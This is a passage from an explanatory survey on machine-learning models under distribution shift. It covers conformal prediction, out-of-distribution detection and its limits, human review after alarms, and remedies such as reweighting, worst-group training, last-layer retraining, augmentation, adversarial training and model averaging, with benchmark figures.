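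A good model can still fail to earn a certificate if it has too few answers. A model with a true error rate of 5% needs 179 answers for an 80% chance of passing. To certify 50 groups at once, such as 50 kinds of request, it needs 450 answers per group. If the true error rate is 9%, just inside the limit, the number rises to 13,407 per group.

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of abstaining. One common version works as follows, for a target of 90% and 99 labelled calibration examples:

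1. For each example, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer.
2. Sort these 99 numbers and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.7.
3. For a new input, include every answer for which 1 minus its probability is at most 0.7, in other words every answer with a probability of at least 30%.

If the model gives cat 55%, dog 35% and fox 10%, the set is cat and dog. The method works because the number for a new example from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the old numbers. It falls in the first 90 places at least 90% of the time, and then the set contains the correct answer.

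This guarantee holds for any model, though a poor one will produce large sets. It requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new examples is equally probable. IID examples meet this condition. Because the guarantee is an average, it can fail, as calibration can, when the mix of inputs changes, for example from mostly clear photographs to blurred ones. If an object belongs to a category the model does not know, the set will never contain the correct answer.

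Priye and colleagues note that some conformal methods reweight the calibration examples to allow for a known change in the inputs. Like importance weighting, this reweighting does not help when the correct answers for the same inputs change.

### Certificates after a shift

Priye and colleagues tested how a certified model performs when its inputs change. They used CLINC, a set of user requests that a classifier sorts by intent, including some outside its scope. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of the total, precision fell to 75.3%, below the default target of 90%. Reweighting the old data to match the exact new mix restored precision to 93.5%, but coverage, the share of requests the model answered, was only 45.5%. Out of 1,000 requests, that means about 425 right answers, 30 wrong ones and 545 requests left for someone else to handle. Using an estimate of the new mix instead gave 68.7%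 coverage, but precision was 86.7%, still below the target.

The researchers also simulated a shift in the correct answers by turning some of the model's confident right answers into errors while leaving the requests unchanged. At a severity of 5%, recalibrating on new labels restored precision to 0.913 but roughly halved coverage, to 0.517. At 10%, the procedure could not certify any answers, so the model abstained on every request.

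They also ran a monitor that labelled 5% of requests and checked the results at 40 points. Within 2,000 probes, it detected a 2.5% shift in the correct answers only 11.3% of the time. Slow detection is expected here, because small changes take many labels to detect. The shifts were artificial and made in one collection of requests, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

### Familiar pictures rated as less likely

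All the detectors discussed so far start from a model trained for another task. A more direct approach is to train a generative model, which learns the distribution of the inputs, and reject any input to which it assigns a low probability density.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that using a model's density estimates to recognise unfamiliar inputs can fail badly. They trained a generative model on CIFAR-10's small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. The average score was 3.464 bits per dimension for new CIFAR-10 pictures and 2.389 for house numbers, where a lower figure means a higher density. Each picture has 3,072 dimensions, so the model gave a typical house number a density about 2 to the power of 3,300 times that of a typical new CIFAR-10 picture. Two other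 types of generative model had the same fault. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not give CIFAR-10 pictures the higher density.

Part of their explanation is that the foreign pictures vary less. Suppose a model has correctly learned that 3,072 independent inputs each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its density is highest when every input is 0, although a real example almost never looks like that. Foreign examples with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5 lie closer to the centre, so the model gives them a higher density, by about 0.54 bits per dimension.

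One response is to flag unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones. In this example, the sum of the squared inputs is about 3,072 for familiar examples, with a standard deviation of about 78, but about 768 for foreign ones, so a two-sided check would easily catch the foreign inputs. It would still miss foreign inputs with ordinary densities, so density would not become a general measure of familiarity. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2023 that generative detectors had not yet been shown to work at ImageNet's scale and were generally less competitive than classifier-based ones.

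### Proofs that detection is impossible in general

A detector usually learns from familiar inputs alone, and the same training data is consistent with many kinds of unfamiliar input. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Zhen Fang (2024) proves several theorems giving conditions under which no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably. Lee and Kang cite a 2022 paper by Fang and colleagues (not the group that studied CLIP) for the related point that theory gives no general guarantee that a detector fitted to one kind of unfamiliar data will work on another.

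One obstacle to detecting unfamiliar inputs is that they can overlap with familiar ones. If a harmless mushroom and a poisonous one can look identical in a photograph, and the training data included only the harmless one, no detector can always tell them apart. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that detection can be impossible even without overlap, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs may lie arbitrarily close together.

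Both papers also give conditions under which detection is possible. In Garov and Chaudhuri's simplest case, every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. A detector can then accept inputs within τ of a training example and reject all others. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training data fill in the familiar region. If that region has a known maximum size, the developer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough.

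The number may be impractically large. Dividing a region into cells a tenth of its width takes 10 cells with one feature but ten billion with ten features. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data have helpful properties that the worst case lacks. The benchmark results fit this view. With ImageNet's categories as the familiar data, detectors reject nearly all plants but accept most pictures in Fi-ImageNet-1k, over half of which show close relatives of their original category, such as another breed or species.

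### After an alarm

When a detector flags an input, the system can abstain, use a simpler fallback or ask a person. Abstaining prevents a wrong answer but leaves the user with no answer, and a strict precision target can make the system abstain on most inputs. Priye and colleagues tested a language model that had to choose which software tool to call. With a precision target of 70%, they could certify it to act on every request. With a target of 80%, they could certify it to act on 79% of requests, and with a target of 90%, only 17%.

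A simpler fallback keeps the service running at a lower standard. A traffic-light controller, for instance, can return to a fixed timetable, though this makes queues longer. The fallback also has to work in the conditions that triggered the alarm. Stopping may be safe for a driverless car on a quiet street but dangerous on a freeway.

People can handle many cases that a program cannot, but they take time and make mistakes. If each check takes two minutes, a person would need nearly 20 hours to check the 590 alarms that the detector raises in 10,000 inputs. If the model is wrong on 2% of familiar inputs and 80% of unfamiliar ones, and the person is always right, the checks would prevent about 86 errors, or one for every 14 minutes of work. That would be a good use of time for medical scans but probably not for sorting holiday photographs. A person who finds that five in six alarms are false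 may also start to check them less carefully.

People have more alarms to check when the input distribution shifts. If half of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar and a detector flags those 5,000, checking them at two minutes each would take about 167 hours. A system that relies on people for safety therefore needs a plan for when they cannot keep up, such as pausing the service.

These drawbacks may affect some users more than others. In another collection of requests, covering 18 everyday scenarios, two of Priye and colleagues' methods certified answers in fewer than six scenarios on average. People whose requests fall outside the certified scenarios would always get the fallback, even if the system's overall coverage looked acceptable.

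Engineers also need to find out what caused the alarms. If the cause is a new category, for example, Dietterich says they can collect pictures of it and retrain the model. If something is blocking the camera in a way the developers did not foresee, he suggests adding a sensor that it does not block.

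## Making models less brittle

Remedies for brittleness differ in what a developer must know about deployment. Some need inputs from the setting where the model will be used, while others need only a list of groups, a guess about what will change, or training data from several sources. Researchers compare them with ordinary training, which minimises the average loss on the training data and is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

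### Reweighting the training data

Suppose that a developer has many unlabelled inputs from deployment, and that covariate shift is the only change. Importance weighting, which can estimate a model's accuracy after a shift, can also change how the model is trained. Training then multiplies the loss on each example by the same weight, the input's frequency in deployment divided by its frequency in training:

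w(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

The weighted average over the training distribution then equals the average loss in deployment, because P(x) cancels:

Σ P(x) · [Q(x) / P(x)] · loss(x) = Σ Q(x) · loss(x)

The developer can estimate the weights without knowing P and Q separately by training a classifier to distinguish training inputs from deployment inputs, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives an input a probability c of coming from deployment, that input's weight is about c/(1 − c).

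Suppose that 98% of 10,000 training photographs show daytime scenes and 2% show night, while deployment photographs are split evenly between the two. To match deployment, each day photograph gets a weight of about 0.51 and each night photograph a weight of 25, so the result depends heavily on 200 night photographs. A common measure of the loss in precision is the number of examples divided by the average squared weight, here 10,000/12.8, or about 780 effective examples. If the training set has no night photographs, weighting cannot help. Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu (2023), in *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, identify the same two weaknesses, missing inputs and very large weights, and reduce them by weighting deployment examples as well as training ones.

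Weighting some training examples more heavily can also have little lasting effect on neural networks. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs and counted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights changed how often the networks answered "dog", but after 1,000 passes through the data they made almost no difference. On average, 82% of 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test picture, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random seed.

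Weighting the training examples probably has little effect on a large network because the network can fit all of them. Once the loss on a night photograph is close to zero, multiplying it by a weight of 25 leaves it close to zero. A small model cannot fit every example, so the weights influence which ones it gets wrong. Byrd and Lipton restored part of the effect with L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters that stops the network from fitting so closely. But the strength of the correction then depends on the size of the penalty, which the formula does not determine.

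Their experiments weighted whole classes, so the results are most relevant to label shift. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), confirmed the early effect and the role of the penalty. It found little difference under covariate shift, possibly because its test data were unsuitable.

### Fine-tuning and adaptation during use

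A developer who has labelled examples from deployment can fine-tune the model by continuing its training on those examples. Unlike importance weighting, fine-tuning can teach the model about inputs that were missing from the original training data, and it can correct for concept shift because the new labels give the new answers.

Fine-tuning a model on more of the old data can be less effective than other ways of making it robust. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) fine-tuned either all of a pretrained medical-imaging model or only its later layers on its original kind of data. On every dataset, both versions did worse under shift than the paper's own method, which left the pretrained features unchanged.

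A model can also adapt while in use, without labels. Many networks subtract an average recorded during training from their internal values. If the recorded average brightness is 100 and a new camera adds 30 to every brightness value, a program can recalculate the average from recent pictures and subtract 130 instead, which cancels the change. Recalculating does harm when the objects themselves have changed. If a late harvest made nearly all tomatoes ripe, a program that grades them by redness would start to rate ripe ones as average.

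Another form of adaptation trains the model on its own confident answers, which can work if most of them are right. The Air Force's missile detector was confident but usually wrong on its new data, so it would have trained mostly on wrong labels. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) described adaptation during use as promising but did not test it.

### Training for the worst group

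Sometimes the developer has no deployment data but knows which groups might become more common. Suppose that 90% of the training data come from one group and 10% from another, and that two models have these accuracies:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Large group | 98% | 93% |
| Small group | 40% | 85% |
| Average with a 90–10 mix | 92.2% | 92.2% |
| Average with an even mix | 69% | 89% |

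An ordinary held-out test cannot show which of these models will be more accurate if the small group's share of the data changes. If that share is s, model A's accuracy is 98 − 58s and model B's is 93 − 8s, so model B is better whenever the share exceeds 10%. Below 10%, model B is a little less accurate. At a share of 5%, for example, it scores 92.6% and model A scores 95.1%.

Training for the worst group looks for models like B. It chooses the parameters θ that achieve

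min over θ of max over g of (average loss of the model on group g)

The average loss on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. A low worst-group loss therefore protects against any change in the mixture, provided that the distribution of data within each group stays the same. In practice, training repeatedly gives more weight to whichever groups have the largest losses.

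Sagawa and colleagues found that training a network for its worst group fails for the same reason that importance weights lose their effect. A network trained this way to recognise blond hair, with the usual settings, fitted all the training pictures, so the loss was near zero in every group. Its worst-group accuracy on new pictures was 41.1%, the same as with ordinary training. Stopping training early raised this to 88.3%, with an average accuracy of 91.8%, compared with 94.8% for the ordinary network trained to the end. On sentence pairs, stopping early raised the method's worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%.

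Accuracy also drops more between training and testing for small groups. In one network trained to classify birds, the drop was 15.4 percentage points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore proposed adding C/√n to each group's training loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant the developer tunes. The added term is ten times larger for a group of 100 examples than for a group of 10,000, so training gives the smaller group more weight.

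### Retraining only the last layer

Training for the worst group requires a group label for every training example. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, needed group labels only for a small separate set. They trained a network as usual, then replaced its last layer with one trained on data in which every group was equally common.

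The last layer computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers produce. If those layers detect both the bird and its background, a new last layer can give the background less weight. A test on Waterbirds pictures showed that an ordinary network does detect the birds. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% when the birds were shown on a plain grey background.

The table compares the method with alternatives on three other tasks. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy and then average accuracy.

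| Method | Hair colour | Sentence pairs | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 46.9% / 95.3% | 65.9% / 82.8% | 55.6% / 92.1% |
| Training for the worst group | 88.9% / 92.9% | 77.7% / 81.4% | 69.9% / 88.9% |
| Retraining the last layer | 88.3% / 91.3% | 74.7% / 82.1% | 70.1% / 87.2% |

Retraining only a model's last layer works nearly as well as training the model to do better on its worst-performing group, and it takes far less computation. It has one setting to tune, and it took minutes on a single GPU even with 1.2 million images.

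Later work suggests that balanced data matter more than which layer is retrained. Earlier researchers had reported gains even when the separate data were as unbalanced as the training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found no improvement over ordinary training in that case, but large gains when the separate data were better balanced. The method will therefore probably do little for a developer who cannot find more examples of the neglected group.

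Retraining only the last layer cannot add features that the network never learned. Doing this on pictures with painted textures raised a ResNet-50's reliance on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and found that it could improve results for the worst-performing group but left the model susceptible to misleading cues.

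### Data augmentation and randomised simulation

A developer who knows only what kind of change to expect, such as different lighting, can use data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples with the same labels. If each photograph appears at many random brightness levels, brightness no longer helps to predict the label, so training does not push the model to rely on it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as removing features. Removing a misleading feature helps, but removing a useful one does harm. Randomly changing the colours would suit a program that reads house numbers but not one that judges whether fruit is ripe.

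Painted textures show both the benefit and the cost. Kirichenko and colleagues compared ResNet-50 networks trained on different versions of ImageNet:

| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy on damaged pictures (ImageNet-C) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.0% | 39.8% |
| Painted textures only | 60.3% | 38.1% |
| Both | 74.6% | 45.7% |
| Both, then ordinary pictures alone | 76.8% | 42.3% |

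Training only on pictures with replaced textures lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by nearly 16 points and brought no improvement on damaged ones. Training on a mix of altered and ordinary pictures lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by only 1.4 points and improved results on damaged ones by 5.9. Finishing the training with ordinary pictures kept a smaller improvement on damaged pictures without lowering accuracy on ordinary ones. None of the networks was deliberately trained on blur, noise or snow, so varied textures seem to have helped with changes that the developers had not simulated.

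Randomised simulation applies the same idea to robots and other systems that act. The simulator draws friction, weights, lighting and sensor delays at random for each practice run, so the controller has to work across the whole range. If the real values fall within that range, the real world resembles one more practice run. A controller that must cope with both ice and dry concrete may move more cautiously on concrete than one trained for concrete alone. Randomising one thing gives little protection against a change in another. The CoinRun agent's training levels varied, for example, but all had the coin in the same place.

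### Adversarial training and its cost

If someone may attack the model, the developer can train it on attacked inputs. For each example, the training program searches for the permitted change δ that raises the loss most, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed example:

min over θ of the average of [max over permitted δ of loss(x + δ, y)]

Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to fool it, greatly reduced the success of attacks on a handwritten-digit classifier. Each training step includes a new search for these inputs. If the search takes ten steps, training requires roughly eleven times as much computation.

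It can also lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. Suppose a model has one strong input, which averages 1 in the direction of the correct answer, and 10,000 weak inputs, which each average 0.02 in that direction. All the inputs vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker can move each one by 0.05.

| | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Model that uses every input in the best proportions | 98.7% | 1.2% |
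| Model that uses only the strong input | 84.1% | 82.9% |

The attacker can reverse each weak input but can barely change the strong one, so adversarial training produces a model that ignores the weak inputs. Because those inputs carry real evidence, this model makes about twelve times as many errors on ordinary data as one that uses them. Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is.

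The protection also covers only the changes the developer allows in training. For example, KataGo still lost to new attacks after practising against known ones.

### Looking for cues that stay reliable

Some developers know nothing about deployment conditions but have training data from several environments, such as different hospitals. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) tries to keep only cues that relate to the answer in the same way in all of them. It splits the model into a part φ that computes features and a simple classifier w that turns them into an answer. It minimises the total loss over all environments while requiring the same w to be the best classifier for φ's features in each one.

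When a model has to tell cows from camels, the background might agree with the label in 95% of one photographer's pictures and 80% of another's, while the animal's shape agrees in 90% of both. The best classifier using only the background would be 95% confident in the first collection and 80% confident in the second, so the background fails the condition. Shape meets it because the best classifier using only shape would be 90% confident in both.

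A combination of unreliable cues can appear reliable by accident. Suppose background is right 95% of the time in one collection and 80% in the other, and lighting is right 80% of the time in the first and 95% in the second. If the cues err independently, both are right in 76% of pictures in each collection and both are wrong in 1%. The number of cues that point to a cow therefore has the same relation to the label in both collections. A model that follows the two cues when they agree, and shape when they don't, scores about 97% in training. In a place where each cue is right only half the time, it scores 70%, while shape alone still scores 90%. Pictures from a third photographer with different habits would probably reveal that the combination is unreliable, but more cues allow more such accidents.

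IRM has also performed poorly in tests. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried it on coloured handwritten digits, an artificial task in which the link between colour and label changes between environments. When they chose each method's settings without data from the test environment, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. When they used that data to choose the settings, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. IRM could find the stable cue, but only with settings that a developer could not have identified without deployment data.

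### Two large comparisons

Those results come from DomainBed, a set of tests that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built because earlier papers had used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. They compared nine methods on seven image datasets. For each dataset, they trained on all environments but one and tested on the one left out. They tried each method with 20 random choices of settings and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table gives average accuracy for six of the methods.

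| Method | Settings chosen with data from training environments | Settings chosen with data from the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| CORAL, which matches the mean and spread of features across environments | 67.2% | 69.1% |
| Mixup, which blends pairs of examples | 67.1% | 69.0% |
| MMD, another way of matching features | 66.8% | 69.4% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 66.0% | 69.2% |
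| Training for the worst environment | 65.5% | 68.4% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than a point on average, and on four of the datasets ordinary training also beat the best previously published results. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that it beat those results because they used a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning. They say the other methods might also improve on their older results with the same care.

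*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. The researchers trained 7,402 networks with nine methods on six datasets, and tried each method with its default settings and ten random alternatives. They also trained models directly on data from the test environment to show what was achievable. The action-recognition rows in the table use video and sound.

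| Task | Ordinary training | Best specialised method | Trained on the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in unfamiliar kitchens | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by people, animals and cartoon figures | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Faults in motors under new operating conditions | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Whether a speaker's opinion is positive | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

The best specialised method for the motors removed more than a quarter of the errors. Dong and colleagues call the gains from such methods marginal, which is fair for the last task but not for this one. No method was best on every task, and the best one for the kitchen videos did worse than ordinary training on the motors. But MOOSA, which gives the network extra exercises such as predicting one kind of input from another, had a higher average accuracy than ordinary training on all four tasks. This is a better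 record than any method had in DomainBed, though it needs confirming on single-input tasks.

In every row, training on the test environment improved on ordinary training by more than the best specialised method did. Developers who can get deployment data should therefore usually do so before trying methods that don't use it. However, the models trained on the test environment had a full training set from it, so the figures do not show how much a few dozen labelled examples would help.

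### Preserving pretrained knowledge and averaging models

Much recent work starts from a model with broad pretraining, which already handles many shifts better. For models that label every part of a picture, newer methods try to preserve what the model learned in pretraining instead of extracting stable features from a small dataset, according to the survey *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025). This approach depends on pretraining having covered similar inputs. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) made CLIP unlearn certain styles of picture, then fine-tuned it with methods meant to keep it robust. On the unlearned styles, methods that relied on the pretrained parameters showed weaknesses.

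Averaging several models is another general remedy. An ensemble runs each model and averages their predictions. This cancels errors that differ between models but not errors they share. If the shared part of the error has variance a and the separate part has variance b, the average of K models has an error variance of

a + b/K

If the models' shared variance is a = 0.4 and their independent variance is b = 0.6, a single model has a variance of 1 and the average of five models has a variance of 0.52. Averaging more models cannot reduce the variance below 0.4. A shortcut that all the networks learned belongs to the shared part, so averaging does not remove it.

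Weight averaging combines several models into one by averaging their parameters, so only one model has to be run. The models usually need to be fine-tuned from the same starting point, because networks trained separately may store similar features in different places. For example, if one network stores beaks in unit 1 and wings in unit 2, and another does the reverse, averaging their parameters would mix beaks and wings in both units.

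*Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) reviews earlier studies and reports that ensemble-based methods often bring substantial improvements where many specialised methods do not. The paper also proposes its own ensemble-based method, so its summary is not neutral. Ovadia and colleagues' results partly support the summary. In their tests on damaged photographs, averaging ten networks gave the best-calibrated predictions.

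### Remedies for language models

Developers of language models use three further remedies: training on varied instructions, retrieval, and reasoning before answering.

Instruction training uses many tasks, each worded in several ways, so that the model's answer depends less on a particular phrasing. Seegmiller and Preum's comparison of user groups suggests that the content of the data matters too. Narrow training has less predictable effects. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) fine-tuned language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on many datasets built in different ways. Every model did poorly on at least one dataset, though for every dataset there was at least one model that did well. A good result on one test that differs from the training data is therefore weak evidence that the model will do well on another.

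Retrieval searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the user's request. It is useful when an answer has changed since training, such as the price of a train ticket, because someone can update the documents without retraining the model. The model still has to read the passages correctly, and the drop in accuracy on MemoReason's fictitious documents suggests that models may be less reliable with new facts than with familiar ones.

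Reasoning before answering lets a model break an unfamiliar problem into familiar steps. This may be why DeepSeek-R1 could count letters that DeepSeek-V3 miscounted. Yet on Golikov and colleagues' rearranged problems, some open reasoning models lost about half their accuracy, while GPT-5.4 lost very little. Reasoning seems to help most when the model can already carry out each step reliably. The models in these studies also differ in many other ways, so the results do not show how much reasoning contributes.

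### How an update can harm old cases

Fine-tuning a model on new data can make it worse on the old kind. Suppose 70% of patients come from hospital A and 30% from hospital B, which has new scanners. A model is right for 95% of A's patients and 70% of B's. After fine-tuning on B's images alone, it is right for 88% of A's patients and 90% of B's. Overall accuracy has risen from 87.5% to 88.6%, but errors at hospital A have more than doubled. The fine-tuning loss did not penalize these errors because it included none of A's patients.

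Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, divide the possible causes of such a change into four parts. Their analysis assumes covariate shift. Let R(old) and R(new) be the average losses of the old and new models on the original kind of input. Then

|R(new) − R(old)| ≤ G₁ + G₂ + D + S

- G₁ is the gap between the old model's loss on its training sample and its loss on the distribution behind that sample. G₂ is the same gap for the new model.
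- D is the difference between the old model's loss on the old sample and the new model's loss on the new sample.
- S is how much the new model's loss differs between the new kind of input and the original kind.

The proof goes from R(old) to R(new) through these four differences in turn, so the total change cannot exceed their sum. Each difference suggests a different repair. Large gaps point to overfitting. D includes the change in the model's outputs, and if that change is large, the fine-tuning may have been too aggressive. S is at most the distance between the two sets of inputs times the maximum rate at which the model's loss changes with distance, so a large S suggests that the new inputs are too far from the old ones.

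The bound limits the size of the change but not its direction, so a large improvement would also raise it. Anjidani and colleagues built a warning score from two of its components, the shift in the inputs and the change in the model's outputs. They tested the score on a model trained on photographs and 20 candidate replacements fine-tuned on sketches. Its rank correlation with the actual harm on photographs was 0.94. At one chosen limit on acceptable harm, it separated harmful updates from safe ones perfectly (AUROC 1.00). A much simpler score, the model's highest class probability, reached an AUROC of 0.98. With only 20 candidates, that difference amounts to at most two wrongly ordered pairs of updates.

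A warning score is most useful when fresh labels for the old kind of input are unavailable. A developer who still has the old labelled test set can run the new model on it and check its performance at each hospital separately. Mixing old examples into the fine-tuning data can also help preserve the old performance.

### An order for limited means

A practitioner with little money and time could try the remedies in this order:

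1. **Label a small sample of deployment inputs**, and keep some of it for testing. Without such a sample, nobody can tell whether a remedy works, and in DomainBed every method did better on average when its settings came from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to collect a few labelled cartoons.
2. **Start from a broadly pretrained model and tune ordinary training well**, with augmentation that imitates the expected changes. In DomainBed this came within 0.2 points of the best method.
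3. **If one group does badly, find more examples of it and retrain the last layer** on balanced data. This takes minutes, and it raised worst-group accuracy on hair colour by 41 points.
4. **If errors remain, fine-tune the whole model** on a mixture of deployment and old examples, then check the old cases before release. The motor results show how much deployment data can add when there are enough of them.
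5. **Average several fine-tuned models**, by their parameters if running more than one costs too much.
6. **Try specialised methods last**, since their gains vary so much between tasks.

Someone who expects attacks should consider adversarial training much earlier, despite its drawbacks. A team that can't get any deployment data has to start with the second step, and has more reason to try a method such as MOOSA.

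The individual steps are better supported by evidence than their order. Neither large comparison tested the whole sequence under one budget, so the order partly reflects how quick each step is to try. Retraining a last layer comes before fine-tuning for this reason, even though fine-tuning can correct more kinds of fault. Until the repaired model passes its tests on deployment data, the system can abstain on uncertain inputs and send them to a person.
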